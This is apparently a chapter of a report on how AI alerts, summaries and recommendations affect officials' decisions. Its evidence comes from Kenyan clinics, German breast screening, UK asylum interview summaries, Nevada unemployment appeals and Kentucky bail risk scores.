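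share of alerts that are true = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.155

About 16% of the alerts are true, although the model classifies 90% of claims correctly. An alert is still informative, because just 2% of all claims contain an error. But caseworkers learn mainly from experience, and nearly one in five would find that their first ten alerts were all false.

Routinely dismissing such alerts can be reasonable. If each takes 10 minutes to check, the 116 alerts take more than 19 hours, or about 64 minutes per error found. Checking is worth that time if an error could lead to a family losing its home, but it may not be if the error is a small overpayment that the next annual review would correct. As with claims flagged at triage, a high override rate can reflect careful checking, and here a perfect checker would dismiss 84% of the alerts.

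Caseworkers can find more errors with a less sensitive model if they pay more attention to its alerts. If the office raises the threshold so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 99%, the caseworker sees about 22 alerts, 12 of them true, and finds 12 errors by checking them all. With the original 116 alerts, a caseworker who checked a random half would find only about 9.

A system that waits for a conflict before showing an alert still needs a strict threshold. Suppose the caseworker alone finds 80% of the errors and wrongly questions 5% of the correct figures, independently of the model. With the original threshold, the system would still show about 97 alerts, and fewer than 4% of them would be true, because the caseworker would already have found most of the errors the model can find. Each true alert would be more useful, because it would catch an error the caseworker missed,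 but the system would interrupt people almost as often as before and be right less often.

The share of true alerts also depends on how common errors are. If 20% of claims had an income error, the original model's alerts would be right 69% of the time. An office could therefore reserve interruptions for types of claim that often contain errors and show the score passively for the rest.

### Automatic delivery compared with delivery on request

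Older medical research supports delivering advice automatically. Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, found that automatic delivery within the clinician's normal workflow predicted whether a system improved practice. Their review covered 70 studies, and the systems improved practice in nearly 70% of them. It also found direct experimental support for giving clinicians feedback on their performance and for asking them to record why they did not follow a recommendation.

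The evidence for automatic delivery is weaker than for those two features because it comes from comparing different trials. Hospitals that built advice into the workflow may also have had better software or more committed managers. Later reviews have disagreed about whether advice works better inside the electronic record. *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, published in 2026, is a plan for a systematic review and has no results yet, so it cannot show whether the 2005 finding holds for current systems.

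Two further experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared on-request and constant display directly. Members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could request it for the other half. They requested it for 26.5% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. With on-request advice, they did slightly worse when the AI was right (odds ratio 0.87, p = 0.049) and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

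In the other experiment, with 77 participants, the AI's answer was always on screen, but a rating of how similar the two faces were appeared either automatically or only on request. Participants requested the rating for only 12.6% of pairs, and overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

Participants who requested the rating were less likely to follow the AI's answer than when the rating appeared automatically. When the answer was right, this lowered the odds of a correct decision by about 30% (p = 0.014). When the answer was wrong, average accuracy was highest after a request, but the gain was not significant. The accuracy results therefore do not fully support the abstract's statement that on-request ratings reduced overreliance.

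Participants also chose when to ask, probably for pairs they found difficult or answers they already doubted. Comparing requested with automatic ratings therefore can't separate the effect of requesting a rating from the effect of the kind of pair that prompts a request. The experiments suggest that what the button shows also matters. People who requested an answer tended to follow it, perhaps because they were undecided, whereas people who requested a similarity rating had already seen the answer and seemed to be looking for reasons to reject it.

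### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has provided AI feedback to clinicians both on request and automatically. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, was introduced in February 2024 as a button in the patient record that clinicians pressed to get a language model's comments on the topics they chose. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers saw many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice.

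The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the system sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour with an explanation. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the entry or leave it.

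*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the details of timing mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Before the designers added the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Closing one red alert could also trigger a check of a half-typed note, which produced another red alert.

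Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need these to choose tests and diagnose the patient.

Penda and OpenAI then studied the tool in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to have it, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without. The software also ran unseen for the clinicians without the tool, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

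### What changed when managers supported the staff

Penda's main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the record was still red. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians with the tool were thus resolving hardly any more of these problems than clinicians who never saw an alert. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good, so too many false alarms do not seem to explain the lack of response.

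From March, managers actively supported the tool's use. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached others and discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. Coaches asked them to write during the visit, when an alert could still change the patient's care.

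The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The tool's effect on errors also grew for three of the four parts of the visit:

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with the tool, first month | Fewer errors with the tool, from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
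| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The percentages are relative to clinicians without the tool. For treatment, the 95% confidence intervals were −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards.

Korom and colleagues credit the support for the improvement, and it probably helped, but Penda did not randomise it, and other things changed during the same weeks. Engineers cut the response time to under three seconds, after earlier delays had made alerts arrive too late. They also refined the prompts, and clinicians gained a month's experience. The size of the change is also somewhat uncertain because the intervals for treatment overlap.

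Another problem with ranking staff by their left-in-red rate is that a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note without changing the care. Notes became longer in the group with the tool, and the physicians who counted errors saw only the written record, so some of the measured drop in errors may reflect better notes. Better notes can't easily explain the whole drop, because wrong prescriptions also became less common. The alerts also tracked quality to some degree, as physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red and 21% of those left in green.

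Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. If people learn to avoid the mistakes that trigger alerts, they will see fewer alerts, which should reduce alert fatigue.

AI Consult had an advantage over the tool in the benefits example because there were more errors to catch. The study's figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits conducted without AI Consult, so even an imperfect model's alerts could often be correct. An office where 2% of cases contain an error could not expect the same response to similar red alerts.

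Even then, support did not reach everyone. The clinicians who left red alerts unresolved in the most visits got worse again towards the end. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the system raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

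### The trial that followed

Four days after that study period ended, researchers began a randomised trial of almost the same tool in 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on 103 clinical officers and 9,347 analysed patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm.

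Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio favoured the tool (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal probably occurred because patients were unevenly spread, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. The trial could not reliably detect a reduction in failures of less than half, so a modest benefit remains possible. Some clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it during the earlier study, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

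Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. If the reviewers are right, much of this was underreliance that false alarms do not justify.

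The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the modest response fits the view that the coaching and rankings mattered in the earlier study. However, the trial did not compare clinicians with and without such support, and the compliance figures alone do not measure influence.

Reviewers also rated the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often in the group with the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever, for instance, did not differ significantly between the groups. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) nonetheless presents the trial as showing better decisions.

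A single alert can still matter a great deal to a patient. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this may be too rare to change the overall failure rate in a trial of this size.

### A safety net in German breast screening

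AI Consult gives feedback while the clinician is filling in the record, whereas the system in Germany's PRAIM study responds only after the radiologist has reached a judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference. For each examination, radiologists could use their usual software or a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

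The viewer combined passive and active delivery. It labelled about 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used a *safety net*. The radiologist read these examinations without any marks from the model. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to decide whether to keep or change the assessment.

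| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
| Safety net triggered by the model's score | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert in fewer than one in 100 examinations and accepted nearly half of the alerts. About 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, a lower share than in the benefits example. This is more acceptable here because the alerts were rare and missing a cancer is far worse than rereading an image. The same share would be very poor for an alert that appeared in one in ten cases.

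The time cost was small in comparison. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds over examinations with a safety net, compared with 30 seconds over those with neither a safety net nor a "normal" label. If the alert caused all of that difference, 2,233 alerts would cost about 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer found. (This is only a rough guide. Suspicious images take longer to read anyway, and the estimate leaves out the consensus conferences and the 337 recalls that found no cancer.)

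Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them, and one flag was enough to call a conference. Some of the cancers might also never have caused harm, since in 61 of them the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to examine this in a follow-up after two to three years.

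The comparison with ordinary screening is less certain than these counts because radiologists chose which viewer to use. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After statistical adjustment for the radiologists and the "normal" label, they were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates hardly differed. Several checks supported the adjustment, but it is less reliable than random assignment.

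The switching also shows that whether the output reaches radiologists depends on the surrounding software. Radiologists moved to the other viewer partly because it let them enlarge all four images together and made it easier to share annotations at a conference. As a result, they had no safety net for the examinations where they were most likely to need it.

The "normal" label may also have influenced radiologists, who spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that carried it. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that such a label could use automation bias to discourage unnecessary recalls. But radiologists may also look less carefully at a cancer that the model has labelled normal. In this study, radiologists did still look at examinations with the label, and found 20 cancers among them.

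### Time pressure and caseload

How long a workflow takes can determine whether an office is willing to use it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of AI support for finding or assessing small growths in lung scans. In the six studies that measured reading time, showing the output from the start shortened it by 11.3% to 30%, while showing the output after a first reading lengthened it by 11% to 26%. In the two studies that compared the workflows for accuracy, the share of growths that radiologists found was about 2 percentage points higher when they saw the output after a first reading.

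If the same percentages applied to a caseworker who normally decides 30 claims a day, they would decide 34 to 43 in the advice-first workflow and 24 to 27 in the judgement-first workflow. A manager with a backlog would need a strong reason to choose the slower one. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) describes the second look as a "time-thief" for experienced radiologists, because they spend it sorting out false positives.

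These timings come mostly from readings of old scans under test conditions, and every study in the review by Ewals and colleagues had a high risk of bias in some respect. Measurements from routine work in the Kenyan clinics conflict. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the system ran many checks. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, and any difference between them was slight. Clinicians in that trial may have spent less time on alerts because nobody was ranking clinicians by how many they cleared. The two studies may also have measured time differently.

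The evidence on whether time pressure changes how people use an output comes from the laboratory. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's figure more weight when they had less time, and Skitka's students, while a joystick task occupied most of their attention, missed events that their aid had not announced. The two Kenyan studies and PRAIM took place in busy clinics and screening units, but none of them assigned clinicians different caseloads, so they can't show what would have happened with fewer patients.

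Under pressure, officials may choose whichever response finishes the case sooner, so the laboratory results do not imply that busy officials will always follow a tool more. If the screen already contains a recommended refusal, accepting it is quickest, and pressure would lead to overreliance. Pressure would instead lead to underreliance if a pop-up prompts them to check the payslips again, because closing it is quickest.

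An office could test this by randomly varying how many claims each caseworker receives per day and whether alerts appear or run unseen, as they did for half of Penda's clinicians. The office could then measure how many errors caseworkers correct without alerts at each caseload, and how many more they correct with them. If alerts stop helping on the busiest days, reducing caseloads may achieve more than improving the alerts.

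## AI summaries read before the case file

A busy caseworker may close an alert unread, but will probably welcome a short summary of a 50-page interview. Summaries influence decisions differently from scores, because they determine which facts the caseworker sees first and, if the caseworker reads nothing else, which facts they learn at all.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

When a caseworker sees a 70% chance that an income figure is wrong but finds nothing wrong in the payslips, they know there is a disagreement to look into. A false statement in a summary can create a similar conflict. If the summary says that an asylum applicant was never arrested and the interview transcript describes an arrest, anyone who reads both can see that one is wrong. But a summary that leaves out the arrest doesn't contradict the transcript, so it gives the caseworker no reason to look further.

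A summary's influence is harder to measure than a recommendation's because there is no override rate to track. Even if every sentence in the summary is true and the official agrees with all of it, the decision may differ from the one the official would have made after reading the whole file.

Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 machine-written summaries of patient records. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes. The software used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at once, so current models may omit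 less. However, the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

### One asylum file from interview to decision

Imagine an applicant who says early in her interview that police arrested her at a protest and released her the next day. Much later, when asked about her family, she mentions that officers came to her mother's house looking for her after she had left the country. The summary includes the arrest and release but not the visit. The visit matters because it suggests the police are still interested in her.

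The caseworker can recover the fact by reading the whole transcript, but searching it for "arrest" would find only the first passage. A caseworker who conducted the interview might remember the visit, but one who took over the file would not.

If nobody notices the missing fact at this point, the decision letter may state that the authorities showed no further interest in her. A quality checker can still catch the mistake by reading the transcript, but not by comparing the letter with the summary, because the two match. If the claim is refused, the applicant can read the reasons and point out on appeal what she told the interviewer, though by then she has waited months longer. If the summary had instead left out a fact that counted against her and the caseworker had granted the claim, she would have no reason to appeal, and the omission would probably never be found.

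### Do summaries miss more than people do?

People also overlook things in long files, so omissions alone do not settle whether summaries do harm. Suppose each of 1,000 transcripts contains one decisive fact. A caseworker reading without help misses it in 10% of them, and the summary omits it in 5%, independently of what the caseworker would miss. Assume also that caseworkers always notice the fact when the summary includes it.

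| How the caseworker works | Files in which the decisive fact is missed |
|---|---|
| Reads only the transcript | 100 |
| Reads only the summary | 50 |
| Reads the summary, then the transcript as carefully as before | 5 |
| Reads the summary, then skims the transcript, missing 40% of what the summary left out | 20 |

With these numbers, the summary helps even if it makes people read less carefully. But skimming raises the number of missed facts from 5 to 20, all in files where the summary was incomplete. If the summary left out the fact in 15% of files, relying on it alone would be worse than having no summary.

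Whether AI or clinicians omit more seems to depend on the task. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4's summaries of simulated general-practice records were less likely to omit important information than clinicians' summaries, although the clinicians' scored slightly higher overall (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10). Clinicians took a median of just over 7 minutes to read a record, in a system where a standard appointment lasts 10 minutes. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, GPT-5.1 and physicians wrote a senior physician's first ward-round record for patients with acute poisoning, and GPT-5.1 made more omissions, averaging 1.45 per record compared with 0.68 for physicians. The newer model did worse relative to people, perhaps because a ward-round record requires more clinical judgement than a summary of existing notes.

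Omissions are also unlikely to affect all applicants equally. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, cites research showing that language models have trouble with ambiguity and subtext and are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. Most of that research predates current models. Still, if an applicant hints at a sexual assault instead of naming it, a model that misses the hint may leave the assault out of the summary.

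### Product reviews and the order of reading

A reader who sees a summary first may read the full file differently. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with a preregistered online shopping experiment involving 278 adults in the United States. Participants considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

Participants saw each product in three stages. They first saw its title, picture and description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and finally whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Each participant was randomly assigned to see either the summary first or the reviews first for every product.

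The researchers reversed the judgements in real Amazon summaries to produce a positive and a negative version of each. They combined these with positive and negative sets of reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews in half of the combinations.

On average, a summary moved participants' attitude 0.64 points in its own direction. The movement was 0.89 points when they read it before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it after them. Most of that difference came from negative summaries, as the estimates from Wang and colleagues' model imply:

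| Summary | Shift in attitude if read before the reviews | Shift if read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

This may be partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made participants favourable, leaving positive summaries little room to raise the ratings.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors the final judgement, but their analysis of order measures the change just after each source, not the final rating. Reviews influenced participants about equally whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, participants changed their attitude 78% of the time after reading the reviews and 54% after reading the summary. Someone misled by a summary could therefore still change their mind after reading the reviews. A summary may also have less effect when read second because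 it has less to add once a person has read the underlying material.

Participants underestimated the summaries' influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues also give 27–28% as the share of all cases in which the summary had more influence, but their other figures imply that the true share was higher. This analysis was exploratory, and "helpful" is not quite the same as "influential", since people may call the reviews helpful for confirming what the summary had already made them think.

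The mechanism could plausibly apply to officials, who also form a first impression from whatever they read first, as the experiments on diagnosis suggest. The effect may not be the same size, however. Shoppers have no training in the decision, no duty to give reasons and no appeal to worry about, and a neutral summary of an interview does not call an applicant good or bad. The experiment also provides little evidence about omissions, because its misleading summaries contradicted the reviews. Participants also had to look at the reviews, whereas an official with a backlog can stop after the summary.

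A larger experiment found a weaker effect of position. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Summaries shifted attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle, but position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Moving a summary down the page may matter less than having people read the evidence first.

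### The Home Office trial

Since a pilot in 2024, the UK Home Office has used a language model, in its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, to summarise asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in two offices. The tool was used by 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

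Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts. This estimate is rough because the times were self-reported and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability.

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers received it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This sensibly protected applicants, but it meant the pilot did not test what caseworkers do when they receive a faulty summary.

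The Home Office measured decision quality, but only weakly. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions with the department's usual quality-assurance tool and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. The evaluation reports neither the proportions nor the sample size. Even if assessors had reviewed all 429 cases and upheld about 90%, the difference between the groups would have been uncertain by about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so the result cannot rule out a modest decline. It also applies only to summaries that had already passed a check.

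None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but Wang and colleagues' results are a reason not to put much weight on that. Some of the less favourable figures also come from small samples. Campaigners often quote the survey finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which represents about 6 of 26 respondents.

### What caseworkers still have to read

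The tool went into general use in April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister responsible at the time, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read the summary and the transcript without comparing them.

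Critics see a contradiction between reading the full record and saving time. The legal opinion argues that if caseworkers read everything carefully to confirm the summary, it is hard to see where the savings would come from. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is probably part of the explanation, but not necessarily all of it. Pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who returns to a file weeks after the interview may no longer need to read the transcript a second time. People can also read a story faster when they already know its outline. A log of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would help to test these explanations.

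Evidence since the rollout is more worrying. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. They failed 22% at a first review, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed there. Those 30 are about 15% of the sample, compared with 9% in the pilot, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because the criteria differ. The pilot counted missing information as a fault. Illingworth reports, from the department's replies to information requests, that specialists now also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot fail a summary by itself. A summary fails if it is inconsistent with the interview or not useful for getting to know the case, so one that reads well but omits a decisive answer could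 pass.

Illingworth estimates that the 203 checks covered about three in every thousand summaries, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. If every case gets a summary, a 15% failure rate would mean about 2,600 unfit summaries a month, nearly all of which would reach caseworkers. Saving 23 minutes per case would free about 6,700 working hours a month. Caseworkers sent only seven error reports in four months, which could mean that they rarely find mistakes or rarely report them.

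The promised increase in speed has not yet appeared in the total number of decisions. The Electronic Immigration Network reports an Open Rights Group analysis that found monthly initial decisions after April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain the fall, so it does not show that the tool slowed decisions. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate is considering an inspection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

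### Drafted decisions in Nevada

A draft decision goes further than a summary because it selects the facts, applies the law to them and writes up an outcome. Nevada's employment department has been preparing to use such drafts to speed up appeals over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, which only referees with specialist legal knowledge can decide. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which presents the state's case for the tool, says people waiting for a ruling may be unable to meet basic needs and that drafts should also make rulings more consistent.

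A model run by Google drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript, and staff check the draft. According to The Nevada Independent, an employee takes three hours on average to review a hearing and write the decision, while the model takes five minutes. But the five minutes cover only the drafting, not the staff's check. To find out whether a draft has left out something a witness said, the checker has to go back to the hearing, and reviewing the hearing is part of the employee's three hours.

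The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that accuracy problems delayed the launch. According to a digest by the aggregator Ground News, the contract required a 90% success rate, and two workers will verify each draft before a referee signs it. If "success" means a correct ruling, a tool that just met the target would produce 4,000 wrong drafts in a backlog of 40,000. Two checkers could catch most of these if they worked independently and started from the hearing record. If both start from the draft, they may overlook the same missing testimony, much as adding a second member did not help Skitka's student crews.

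### Safeguards and what they can catch

The most obvious safeguard is to link each statement in the summary to the passage it is based on. The Home Office's designers left links out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some users said that they saved little time as a result. Links make false statements quicker to find but don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. The same information could also be used to shade the parts of the transcript that the summary draws on, so that a caseworker can see which pages it left out. None of the studies described here tested this.

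The legal opinion suggests an index instead of a summary, such as a list of the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. An index sends the caseworker to the applicant's own words. It can still miss a passage, but a caseworker who opens the transcript at a listed paragraph may notice relevant passages nearby.

Caseworkers could also read the key documents first and the summary afterwards. *First Impressions* indirectly supports this order, since summaries had less than half as much effect on attitudes when they came second. The summary would then help catch what the caseworker had overlooked, as in the third row of the table above. Summaries would save much less time this way, so an office might require this order only for files that are long, disputed or heading towards refusal. The opinion also recommends software that makes officials open the source material and records that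 they did. This would stop caseworkers from ignoring the transcript altogether, but they could still open it without reading it.

The applicant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact. Applicants can correct the record of their interview but not the summary, which they never see, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that officials do not tell them it exists. Showing them the summary before the decision would take time and require translation, and some applicants would have no lawyer to help. In court, both sides can already correct the judge's understanding of the case at a hearing, which is partly why the legal opinion accepts that summaries may suit a judge facing years of correspondence.

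The instructions given to the model also need checking, but the Home Office has refused to publish the ones it uses. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law (2025)* describes a method that an office could use. Models summarised court cases in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and people with legal training rated how well a sample of the summaries included the key facts. Anyone rating summaries of asylum interviews this way should list the important facts from the transcript before opening the summary, so that they are not in the same position as a caseworker who reads the summary first.

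## Giving officials a score or a recommended action

An official given a summary of the facts or a risk score must still decide what to do. Many tools also recommend an action, such as releasing a defendant or refusing a claim. A model cannot derive that recommendation from data alone, because it depends on how likely each kind of mistake is and how bad it would be.

### One defendant under two cut-offs

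From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a 12-question checklist to predict whether an arrested person would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Suppose a man has a verified local address but no verified means of support (1 point), a past misdemeanour conviction (2 points) and an earlier case still pending (7 points). He scores 10 out of 24, which counts as moderate risk.

The cut-off a state chooses can change the recommendation a judge hears, even when the defendant and the prediction are the same. A defendant who scores between 2 and 14 gets a recommendation for release without money bail if the state recommends it for everyone below 14, but not if the cut-off is 2.

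*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses two cut-offs, 14 and 4, to explain how a recommendation differs from a prediction. Kentucky's legislature chose 14 because it wanted less use of money bail. That cut-off covered about 90% of cases, although judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched what judges were already doing, and the same checklist could have been used with either cut-off.

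Two people can therefore accept the same prediction and disagree about the recommendation. If 15 of every 100 defendants with a given score miss court, one judge may think it wrong to jail the other 85, while another may think 15 missed hearings are too many. Better data could make the estimate of 15 more accurate but would not settle that disagreement. The 2020 analysis of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin suggested that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. That criticism applies to the formula that converts scores into bail conditions, and not necessarily to the scores.

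### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot separate their effects, but Kentucky already had the score when it added the recommendation.

Under money bail, a defendant must put up money to leave jail. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In the period Albright studied, a pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of each booking, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention whether the checklist rated the risk low, moderate or high. The judge did not hear the points behind the label and usually decided within a few minutes.

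A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright analysed more than 130,000 initial bail decisions made while the checklist stayed the same. The law had also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because this change would have altered the mix of defendants.

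Part of the analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, and high-risk defendants, who did not. Anything that affected all defendants equally, such as crowded jails, cancels out. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31% by about 16 percentage points, or roughly half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

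Albright treats this 50% as an upper bound on the recommendation's effect because the law also required the phone call to include the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have started hearing the risk level and the recommendation on the same day, so the 50% may include their response to both.

### Defendants just either side of the line

Another part of the analysis covers only defendants near the cut-off. Defendants who score 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk, but only those who score 13 get the recommendation. After the law took effect, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

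The recommendation accounts for only part of that jump. A person who scores 13 rather than 14 also gets the label "moderate" instead of "high" and is less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the jump at the same cutoff was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one, a method known as *differences-in-discontinuities*, leaves 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

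Some judges may not have heard risk levels before the law, so Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Line | What differs across it after the law | Jump before the law | Jump after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

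If every judge had already been hearing the labels, the jump between 5 and 6 should have been the same before and after the law. It was 80% as large before, which suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the higher line, which leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation alone, or a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

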